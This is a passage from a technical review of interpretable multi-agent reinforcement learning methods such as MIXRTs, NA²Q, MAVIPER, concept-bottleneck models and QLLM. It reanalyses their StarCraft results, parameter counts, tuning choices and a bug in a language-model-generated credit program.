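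The StarCraft comparison covers nine maps. According to Liu and colleagues, MIXRTs learned slightly faster than the other methods on the Easy maps, came close to the best of them on most harder maps and beat them all on `6h_vs_8z`. The results are averages over the eight runs according to the text, but medians according to the captions. The difference matters for judging stability, because one failed run may not change the median. If seven runs won 80% of their battles and one won none, the median would be 80% and the average 70%.

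Final win rates are also available on three maps for different combinations of agents and mixers. The number after each ± is the spread between training runs.

| Agents | Mixer | `5m_vs_6m` | `3s5z` | `8m_vs_9m` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | VDN | 74.0 ± 8.4 | 82.0 ± 8.1 | 75.8 ± 14.0 |
| Recurrent networks | QTRAN | 55.5 ± 11.3 | 18.0 ± 14.3 | 71.1 ± 17.2 |
| Recurrent networks | Mixing trees | 69.2 ± 15.4 | 87.9 ± 5.0 | 78.9 ± 10.4 |
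| Recurrent tree cells | Mixing trees | 71.9 ± 12.7 | 84.0 ± 11.8 | 84.8 ± 9.2 |

This is the best test in either paper of how much readability reduces performance, because it changes one part at a time. The first and third rows differ only in the mixer. The third and fourth differ only in the agents, so they show what happens when readable trees replace the recurrent networks that make the decisions.

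### Which gaps are real?

The next table gives the change in win rate in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets. The intervals assume that the spreads are standard deviations over each method's eight runs.

| Change | `5m_vs_6m` | `3s5z` | `8m_vs_9m` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing trees replace VDN's sum | −4.8 (−18.4 to 8.9) | +5.9 (−1.5 to 13.2) | +3.1 (−10.2 to 16.5) |
| Tree cells then replace the networks | +2.7 (−12.5 to 17.9) | −3.9 (−14.1 to 6.3) | +5.9 (−4.7 to 16.4) |
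| Both changes together | −2.1 (−13.8 to 9.7) | +2.0 (−9.0 to 12.9) | +9.0 (−3.9 to 21.9) |

All nine intervals include zero, so none of these gaps shows that trees are better or worse. Even the 9-point lead on `8m_vs_9m` is compatible with trees being 3.9 points worse. Averaged over the three maps, the version with trees throughout is 3 points ahead of recurrent networks with VDN, with an interval from −3.5 to 9.4. It is therefore unlikely to be much worse than VDN on these maps, but it could still be two or three points worse.

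Liu and colleagues write that MIXRTs was slightly superior to the other methods on the three Hard maps and that the mixing trees compute joint values more effectively than VDN. But VDN has the highest win rate on `5m_vs_6m` in their own table.

MIXRTs' leads over QTRAN are more reliable. They are 66 points on `3s5z` and 16 on `5m_vs_6m`, both well beyond the noise, though the 14-point lead on `8m_vs_9m` is not. But QTRAN won only 18% of its battles on `3s5z`, so it is easy to beat. The table has no row for QMIX or QPLEX, which would be more informative comparisons.

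A good part of the spread may come from short tests. Ten of the twelve averages in the win-rate table match a whole number of wins out of 256, as expected if eight trained models each fought 32 battles. In 32 battles, a model with a long-run win rate of 75% can easily score anywhere from 60% to 90%. Such chance variation accounts for about 40% of the variance in the VDN and MIXRTs results.

Researchers would need about 75 training runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points on one map. If they tested each trained model on 1,000 battles instead of 32, about 44 runs would be enough. Testing on more battles would also have narrowed the published intervals without any new training.

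### Trees that learn alone

Liu and colleagues also trained three kinds of trees without a mixer: ordinary soft decision trees, the cascading trees of Ding and colleagues, and recurrent tree cells. They used independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns separately from the team reward and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

The recurrent tree cells clearly outperformed the other two on every map tested, and their results varied less. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher performance to memory and the greater stability to combining many trees. Both explanations are plausible, but they didn't vary the memory and the ensemble separately. A run with 32 soft trees and no memory would show how much the memory adds.

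MIXRTs did better than all three independent versions. It uses the same kind of agents as the independent recurrent cells, so its improvement over them comes from training the agents together through the mixer. Learning to divide the reward seems worthwhile for a team of readable agents.

Making MIXRTs easier to read worsens its performance. It improved as its agent trees and mixing trees became deeper, and it was unstable when the ensemble was small. The version with a win rate close to VDN's has 32 trees for each agent's values, while the small trees that people can follow by hand did worse. Deeper trees also learned faster and won more in all three independent versions, though the recurrent cells depended less on depth.

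Like the NA²Q paper, this one chose a model size that performed well and was still more readable than a neural network, then compared that size with the baselines. The comparison shows whether a compromise exists, but not how well the model would perform if it had to be small enough for a person to check every decision.

### Counting parameters and hours

Liu and colleagues write that MIXRTs has over 49% fewer parameters than QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX. Their own counts allow a check.

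| Map | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN | MIXRTs | Saving against QMIX | Saving against QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `3m` | 28,297 | 46,058 | 58,495 | 20,880 | 54.7% | 64.3% |
| `8m` | 32,462 | 83,663 | 79,860 | 37,040 | 55.7% | 53.6% |
| `2s3z` | 31,883 | 67,628 | 72,021 | 34,448 | 49.1% | 52.2% |
| `5m_vs_6m` | 30,412 | 61,933 | 68,102 | 28,752 | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| `3s5z` | 35,534 | 95,951 | 89,076 | 48,560 | 49.4% | 45.5% |
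| `8m_vs_9m` | 32,911 | 86,224 | 82,097 | 38,592 | 55.2% | 53.0% |
| `MMM2` | 39,250 | 124,179 | 107,904 | 62,736 | 49.5% | 41.9% |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 32,206 | 73,871 | 76,020 | 35,440 | 52.0% | 53.4% |

MIXRTs has fewer parameters than QMIX on all eight maps, and far fewer than QPLEX, which has 955,704 on `MMM2`. It also has fewer than QTRAN on every map except `3s5z` and `MMM2`. VDN is smaller than MIXRTs on every map except `3m` and `5m_vs_6m`.

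Having fewer parameters than QMIX also matters less after training, because these counts include the mixers, which the agents don't need in battle. VDN's sum has no parameters, so its count is the size of the agents' network. QMIX uses a recurrent network with the same 64-number memory, which suggests that about 85,000 of its 124,179 parameters on `MMM2` belong to the mixer and that its agents alone are about as small as VDN's. Liu and colleagues don't report how the parameters of MIXRTs divide between agents and mixer, so there is no corresponding figure for its agents.

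Training took 1 to 20 hours per map for NA²Q and 1 to 15 hours for MIXRTs on the same model of graphics card, so both are practical to train. Neither paper gives times for VDN or QMIX on that card, so we can't tell whether NA²Q and MIXRTs are slower than the methods they would replace.

### Equal settings and suitable settings

The result of a comparison can depend on how carefully the baselines were tuned. In the NA²Q experiments, every agent network used the same learning rate, 0.0005. SHAQ's developers had tuned its learning rate for each map, but Liu and colleagues didn't, because they considered it unfair to the other methods. Using one rate prevents SHAQ from gaining an advantage through per-map tuning, but a rate that suits NA²Q may not suit SHAQ.

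CDS did worse in these experiments than in its own paper, which is a reason for concern. Liu and colleagues suggest that CDS's emphasis on diverse behaviour makes learning unstable. Unsuitable settings could also explain the difference, and the experiments can't show which explanation is right.

The exploration schedule could also affect performance, especially on `6h_vs_8z`, where both readable models have some of their most impressive results. Agents begin training by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions then falls to 5%. In the NA²Q experiments, this took 100,000 steps on the Super Hard maps, which is only 2% of the 5 million training steps on `6h_vs_8z`. Xu and colleagues used 200,000 steps. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 1 million on `6h_vs_8z` to compare QMIX with MRVF, a new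 method meant to keep teams from settling on a suboptimal joint action.

With that slower schedule, the difference between MRVF and QMIX was slight. The failure of so many baselines on `6h_vs_8z` is therefore weaker evidence for additive mixers than it first seems, though QMIX might still not have caught up with NA²Q if it had explored for longer. Finding out would require giving each method the same budget for tuning learning rates and exploration schedules, then comparing the best version of each on new training runs.

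Comparing MIXRTs with better baseline results from other papers is risky because the training conditions may differ, and Liu and colleagues warn in the NA²Q paper that results from different versions of StarCraft II are not comparable. For example, QMIX won more than 95% of its battles on `3s5z` in the 2020 experiments of Rashid and colleagues, while MIXRTs won 84%, but this gap of at least 11 points may not be due to readability. The papers also rate the map's difficulty differently: Rashid and colleagues class it as Easy, while both readable-model papers class it as Hard.

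### When the battles stop repeating themselves

A good win rate for MIXRTs doesn't establish that its trees have learned to use their observations in a sophisticated way. Each map in the original StarCraft challenge always has the same units, and on many maps an agent that observes only the number of steps that have passed can still win a noticeable share of the time.

SMACv2 makes memorised plans less useful by varying the starting positions and unit types from battle to battle. In the five-against-five Protoss battles, each unit can be a Stalker (45% chance), a Zealot (45%) or a Colossus (10%), so 21 different teams are possible. SMACv2 also uses the game's true ranges for sight and attack.

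Xu and colleagues tested NA²Q in three of these scenarios, each with five units per side. They report that QCoFr was significantly better than all the other methods, and that SHAQ was marginally stronger than the rest. They describe no clear advantage for NA²Q over QMIX. NA²Q's lead on the original maps may therefore not carry over to less predictable battles.

Two other papers report conflicting results on how much the choice of mixer matters in SMACv2. Neither includes NA²Q or MIXRTs, but both include QMIX, which shares NA²Q's restriction to monotonic mixers. In *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), VDN was not competitive in most scenarios. QMIX sometimes learned quickly at first but often finished behind the best methods. Adding a thin layer that removes the monotonic restriction often kept QMIX's fast start and improved its final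 results.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point*, by contrast, reports that MRVF earned a slightly higher average return than QMIX in SMACv2 but won about as many battles. The paper's explanation is that SMACv2 inherits the original challenge's reward rules, which make rewards nearly monotonic, so a mixer without the monotonicity restriction has little to gain. This result deserves some weight because it weakens the case for the more powerful method the paper proposes. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that QCoFr did about as well or slightly better without the IGM requirement on three of the original maps.

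If the monotonic restriction barely reduces performance, NA²Q should perform about as well as more powerful mixers in SMACv2. VDN's poor results are more worrying for MIXRTs, which also sums individual values, although its weights change with the state. Testing MIXRTs in SMACv2 would show whether those weights are enough to avoid VDN's problems. It would also help explain the Medivac's high credit on `MMM2`, because unit types in SMACv2 change from battle to battle, so the mixer can't learn to favour the healer based only on which agent it is.

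Such a test should report returns as well as win rates, because the two don't always agree in SMACv2. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition* attributes this to rewards that don't perfectly match the goal of defeating the enemy. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* treats the return as the better measure because the algorithms try to maximise it. The return has another advantage for readable models, because their credits divide it among the units. A unit that deals a lot of damage in a lost battle can deserve high credit for the reward it earned, even though it added nothing to the win rate.

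## How do copied trees, concept layers and generated code compare?

NA²Q makes the division of credit readable and leaves the agents' networks alone, while MIXRTs replaces both the mixer and the agents with trees. Other researchers have made different parts of the system readable:

| Approach | What each agent decides | How the team's value is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Trees copied from trained networks | Readable | Not covered |
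| Evolved trees | Readable | Not covered |
| Concept layer inside each agent | Partly readable | Hidden in the mixer |
| Concept layer inside the mixer | Hidden in a network | Partly readable |
| Credit rule written as code | Hidden in a network | Readable |

### Copying a trained network

The simplest way to copy a network is to record it playing and fit a decision tree to the recording. But the recording covers only the situations the network reaches. After the tree makes its first mistake, it may reach a situation that is not in the recording, and its next choice is likely to be worse.

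Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this in a method called VIPER, which repeats four steps:

1. The current tree plays, and the algorithm records the states it reaches. In the first round the network plays instead.
2. The network labels each of these states with the action it would have taken.
3. The algorithm adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and draws a training set from the collection, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
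4. A standard algorithm for hard trees fits a new tree to that set.

VIPER then keeps the best tree from all the rounds. In step 3, the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

$$V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s, a)$$

which is the gap between the value of the network's own choice and the value of the worst action. If a Stalker's best action is worth 8 and its worst is worth 7.9, the gap is 0.1. If the worst is worth 2, the gap is 6, and the state is 60 times as likely to enter the training set.

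A tree can agree with the network nearly all the time and still play badly. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which a policy that disagrees with the network on a tiny share of steps earns nothing, while one that disagrees on a large share earns almost the full reward.

Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly on the cart pole, a toy version of Pong, and Atari Pong. In Atari Pong, the trees received the positions of the objects instead of the picture. They were about a tenth the size of trees from an earlier loop that ignored how serious each mistake was. A thousand nodes is a lot for a person to read, but a computer can check a hard tree exhaustively. In the toy Pong game, such a check found a starting position from which the tree would lose. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

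### Copying a whole team

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to several agents. The paper's simpler version, IVIPER, copies one agent at a time into a tree while that agent's teammates keep using their networks. Each tree therefore learns to play with expert teammates, but ends up playing with other trees, which make mistakes.

MAVIPER trains the trees together. All of them play when the algorithm collects examples, and the weight of an example allows for anything the teammates might do:

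$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u}_{-i}}\Big[Q_i(x, \pi_i^*(x), \mathbf{u}_{-i}) - \min_{u_i} Q_i(x, u_i, \mathbf{u}_{-i})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the agents' joint observation and $\pi_i^*(x)$ is the action agent $i$'s network would take. In the food game, the team earns 1 if at least one of two agents eats. IVIPER assumes that the expert teammate eats, so agent 1's choice makes no difference and the example gets a weight of 0. MAVIPER also considers the case where the teammate doesn't eat. Agent 1's choice then changes the reward by 1, so the average over both cases is 0.5. The example stays in the training set, and agent 1's tree can learn to eat in case its teammate's tree fails to.

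This weight resembles a difference reward with the agent's worst action as the default. MAVIPER estimates how much each agent's choice matters, but uses the estimate only to select examples. The finished trees contain actions but no values, so a reader can't recover the estimate from them.

The algorithm also grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level to one tree, it predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each example and drops the examples where too few agents would act correctly. In the box game, for example, a tree gains little from using nodes to decide when to lift if the teammate's tree won't lift.

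Milani and colleagues tested both versions in three games in which agents move around a plane for 25 steps. They limited the trees to a depth of 6 and copied them from networks trained with MADDPG, a method that gives each agent a critic with access to all agents' actions.

| Game | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical deception | Two defenders cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is the real one | Share of episodes in which each side succeeds |
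| Cooperative navigation | Three agents cover three targets without colliding | Total distance from each target to the nearest agent |
| Predator-prey | Two slow predators chase two faster prey around two obstacles | Number of collisions |

When one MAVIPER tree of depth 6 replaced one network, the team kept more than 75% of its original performance in every game. IVIPER did the same except for the adversary in physical deception. In a harder test, trees of depth 4 replaced a whole team and faced a range of opponents. MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77% of episodes, compared with 33% for IVIPER and 24% for simple imitation. MAVIPER was significantly better at every depth in cooperative navigation, but in predator-prey it had a significant lead over IVIPER in only two of six comparisons.

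The trees help explain the defenders' results. MAVIPER's two defenders mostly used features of different targets, while both of IVIPER's concentrated on the real one. This left the other target uncovered and made it easier for the adversary to guess which was real. A reader can see how the defenders divided their roles without any credits for each agent, but the trees don't show how much either defender added to the team's success.

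These trees also have no memory. This matters less in a 25-step game on an open plane than in StarCraft, where the networks a tree would copy rely on memory.

*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduces HYDRAVIPER, a faster version of the method. HYDRAVIPER weights examples by their value to the team, divides large groups of agents into smaller teams that train together, and limits how much time the algorithm spends playing. The paper reports that, in tests that included traffic signal control, HYDRAVIPER performed comparably to MAVIPER, and even to the original networks, in less time than IVIPER needs.

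### Evolving trees

Decision trees can also learn without gradients or a network to copy. *A Coach-Based Quality-Diversity Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* uses an evolutionary search to find the tests in each tree and Q-learning to fill in the leaves. A Stalker's tree might have a leaf for "Zealot near, health low". As the agent plays, Q-learning updates the value of each action at that leaf, so the agent can choose the one with the highest value. Evolution changes the tests and keeps trees that do well.

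The search method, MAP-Elites, keeps the best solution of each kind, across many kinds, instead of only the best overall. This makes the whole population less likely to settle on one mediocre strategy. In the team game used for testing, the search optimises a coach agent as well as the players.

The leaves of the resulting hard tree show the action values as well as the chosen action, which is more than a MAVIPER tree shows. These values rank one agent's options but don't divide the reward between teammates.

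### Concepts that people choose

A tree node that tests "enemy 3's relative y-position" is readable but not very informative. A concept bottleneck instead makes the model calculate quantities that are meaningful to people, such as "my teammate is in danger", and base its decision on those alone. People have to supply the correct values during training so that the model learns to calculate each concept.

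In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an expert provides the concepts and can correct the agents' predictions of them while the agents are running. If an agent wrongly predicts that its teammate is safe, the expert can change the prediction, and the agent acts on the new value. The concepts made learning more stable and efficient, and the corrections partly made up for differences between the simulator and real conditions.

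Corrections can also serve as experiments. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses them to find out when a team has learned to coordinate, which facts about teammates the coordination depends on, and whether one agent has become lazy. If overwriting everything an agent predicts about its teammates doesn't affect its performance, it probably isn't coordinating with them. This directly tests how the concepts affect behaviour. NA²Q's credits and MIXRTs' weights don't allow such a test, because they belong to a mixer that the agents don't use in play.

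### Concepts in the mixer

Two later methods add concept layers to value decomposition. Both share two authors with NA²Q and MIXRTs, and neither has a clear source of human labels.

Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the concepts in the mixer. Their method, CMQ, calculates

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_k \alpha_k \big[p_k\, Q_k^{+} + (1 - p_k)\, Q_k^{-}\big] + f(s)$$

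where $p_k$ is the probability that concept $k$ is active and $\alpha_k$ is its credit weight. $Q_k^{+}$ and $Q_k^{-}$ are two different weighted sums of all the individual action values, one for when the concept is active and one for when it isn't. All the weights depend on the global state. Ge and colleagues use 16 concepts.

In any state, this is still a weighted sum of the individual values plus a baseline, like Qatten's. The formula fixes each agent's total multiplier but not how it is divided among concepts. For example, if two concepts each have a credit weight of 0.5, the total is $Q_1 + Q_2$ whether the concepts contain $2Q_1$ and $2Q_2$ or both contain $Q_1 + Q_2$. A reader would see two individual tasks in the first version and two forms of teamwork in the second.

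Ge and colleagues describe the concepts as supervised, but later say the structure emerges "without supervision". The only loss they give is the temporal-difference error. Their training procedure sometimes replaces a predicted concept with its true value, but they don't explain where the true value comes from. Knowing whether the concepts had labels could settle which account is right. The concepts also have no names. Ge and colleagues show that they form clusters, but a cluster can be distinct without corresponding to anything a person would recognise.

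Ge and colleagues also propose correcting concepts at test time, but they report no results from doing so. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1, an expert who knows that the concept is active can set the probability to 1. With $Q_k^{+} = 4$ and $Q_k^{-} = 2$, this raises the concept's value from 2.2 to 4. However, each agent chooses its action from its own network, so the correction changes the estimate of the team's value but not what the team does.

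Their example battle on `2s3z` shows another problem. Agent 5 has a high contribution while enemies attack it and a strongly negative one after it dies. A dead unit has only one action, so its difference reward is zero. The negative contribution may be a useful sign that the team has lost a unit, but it doesn't measure anything the unit did at that step.

Ge and colleagues report that, with five runs per map, CMQ's win rates on Super Hard maps were nearly 20% higher than those of the best existing methods, except on `3s5z_vs_3s6z`. They compared CMQ with SHAQ and QPLEX, among others, but not with NA²Q or MIXRTs, so the results don't show whether concepts are a better way to make a mixer readable.

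### Concepts in the agents

*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the concepts inside each agent's value network and keeps QMIX's mixer. Its method, ELV, uses a recurrent network to summarise the agent's history and a concept layer to turn that summary into a set of concepts. Attention weights then determine how much each concept affects the action values. This makes each agent's decisions partly readable, but how credit is divided among the agents remains as hard to read as in QMIX.

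The concepts get their meaning from reconstruction. A decoder has to reproduce the agent's observation from them, and after training the researchers measure how strongly each concept affects each reconstructed feature. They then assign every feature to a different concept so that the total strength is as high as possible. This produces a tidy list of names even when the concepts are mixed up:

| | Effect on health | Effect on distance |
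|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Concept 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The best assignment matches concept 1 to "health" and concept 2 to "distance", with a total of 1.6 instead of 1.5. But concept 1 affects distance almost as much as health, and more than concept 2 does. The names also describe what the decoder does with a concept, which may differ from how the concept affects the action.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a battle between small teams. At first, agent 1 divides its attention almost equally between its two teammates (0.502 and 0.498). Later, agent 3 chases an enemy while agent 1 supports it from a distance, and agent 1's dependence on agent 3 rises to 0.541. The researchers interpret this as a clear asymmetry, but it is about four percentage points from an equal division, and it is hard to know whether that is large without knowing how much these values usually vary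 during a battle.

ELV did better than QMIX, which uses the same mixer, and better than NA²Q and the other baselines in most of the StarCraft tests. Sun and colleagues attribute the lead over QMIX mainly to the concepts, but ELV's exploration reward could explain part of it. ELV rewards agents for reaching situations where it predicts the next concepts incorrectly. On `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, the full method won more than 90% of its battles, but without this reward it got stuck in a poor strategy.

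The methods also differ in the information their agents use. According to the published equations, an agent's attention weights depend on every agent's concepts, including during play, so each agent would need to receive its teammates' concepts at every step to calculate its own action values. QMIX's agents don't communicate this way, so a fair comparison would give them the same information.

Removing the decoder hurt performance most on `6h_vs_8z`. Sun and colleagues suggest that reconstruction keeps concepts stable across diverse unit types. The decoder may well help on that map, but not for that reason, because all six units on the team are Hydralisks.

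### Credit rules written by a language model

A mixer could also be a short program that anyone who reads code can follow. In Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, a language model writes the program from a description of the game. The program has the form

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i f_w^i(s)\, Q_i(\tau_i, u_i) + f_b(s)$$

where $f_w^i$ calculates agent $i$'s credit weight from the state and $f_b$ is a baseline. Nothing in the program changes during training. Only the agents' networks learn.

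In each of three rounds, one language model writes three candidate programs. The system runs each program on sample inputs and returns any error message to the model to fix. A second language model then chooses the candidate it judges most coherent and best suited to the task, and the first model starts the next round from that candidate. Neither check compares the credit weights with what the agents contributed.

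The game description can contain much of the answer. For `3s_vs_5z`, Li and colleagues wrote that agents that kite successfully while attacking should get higher weights and that dead agents should get none. If the generated program gives a kiting Stalker more credit, this reflects the researchers' view of the game. In NA²Q, by contrast, the kiting Stalker's high contribution came from training, so it is at least some evidence of what the model learned.

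Li and colleagues print the complete program for a football task in which a goalkeeper and three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. The program is meant to give most of the credit to the player who has the ball near the opponent's goal, and to favour players close to the ball when the team doesn't have it.

The program gets possession wrong. In the game description, a 1 in the first of three positions means that nobody has the ball, and a 1 in the second means that the learning team has it. The program takes a 1 in the first position to mean that the learning team has the ball. When the team does have the ball, the program therefore uses the weights for winning it back.

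Suppose an attacker has the ball halfway between the centre and the goal, with a teammate 0.2 units away on each side and the goalkeeper on the other goal line. The table compares the printed program with one that correctly identifies both possession and the player with the ball.

| Player | Intended credit weight | Weight from the printed program |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with the ball | 0.966 | 0.308 |
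| Each of the other attackers | 0.012 | 0.261 |
| Goalkeeper | 0.009 | 0.169 |

Correcting the possession test wouldn't be enough, because the program looks for the player with the ball in four entries that the game description marks as invalid. In the description of a related football task, the same positions identify the observing agent, whether or not it has the ball.

The code is a faithful explanation because it is exactly what the mixer computes, but it does not implement the credit rule that Li and colleagues describe. Its readability is an advantage, since anyone can find the mistake by comparing the program with the game description. A similar mistake in QMIX's weights would be very hard to spot.

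Li and colleagues report that QLLM beat its baselines in football. If they trained with the program printed in the paper, the agents learned to play well despite a rule that identified possession incorrectly. The networks can adapt their individual values to whatever weights the program produces, much as they adapt to equal weights in VDN, so a high score is weak evidence that a credit rule is correct.

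QLLM also did better than QMIX, QPLEX and Qatten on the two StarCraft maps tested, `3s_vs_5z` and `2c_vs_64zg`. A version with a single draft and no second model was only slightly better than QMIX. On these maps, 2 million training steps took an average of about 9.05 hours with QMIX and 5.38 hours with QLLM. One round of writing the program took about 15 minutes.

A fixed program is unusually easy to test before training. In the foraging example where agents of levels 1, 2 and 1 surround food of level 3, a tester could check whether the essential agent gets the highest weight. Running thousands of such cases would take seconds and would catch errors in the weights, but the contributions would still depend on the individual values that the networks learn later.

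### Copy a network or train a readable model?

The usual objection to copied trees is that they differ from the original network. The consequences depend on which one chooses the actions. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the explanation may be false wherever the two disagree. *MoËT* (2019) therefore measures how closely a copy follows its teacher separately from how much reward it earns. If the tree replaces the network, as Milani and colleagues intend, its explanation is faithful because the tree is the policy, but it may perform worse than the network.

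Copying makes optimisation easier. Bastani and colleagues found that an earlier method for training trees directly by reinforcement learning couldn't solve even the simple cart-pole task. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, point out that such methods tried to represent action values accurately, which made the trees much larger than necessary. A policy only has to rank retreating above attacking, not estimate that one is worth 6.2 and the other 5.8. Their method adds a node only when the expected gain in the policy's reward is large enough.

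Liu and colleagues write in the MIXRTs preprint that soft trees trained directly work in simple single-agent tasks but lose either performance or readability in complex team tasks. MIXRTs uses 32 trees for each agent's values. MAVIPER uses one tree per agent, and with a depth of 6, a reader follows at most six tests to reach each decision. But these papers don't show that MAVIPER's trees would be good enough for StarCraft. Both groups used landmark games, but even those results can't be compared directly, because Milani and colleagues measured distances while Liu and colleagues counted the landmarks covered.

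Copying can also miss the best small tree, which may not resemble the network. For example, a network might steer a robot through a narrow gap where a small tree would crash. A longer route might suit the tree better, but the tree never learns it because the network never chooses it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, and optimises small trees directly instead.

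A team could be trained with NA²Q and its agents copied into trees, with the mixer kept to explain the credit, but the individual values would need further training on the trees' own games before the credits described the new team. Without that training, the mixer could still calculate contributions for the actions the trees choose, but its individual values would estimate the reward that follows if the original networks keep playing. If the trees are worse at kiting, for example, the mixer could give a Stalker high credit for starting a manoeuvre that its tree can't finish.
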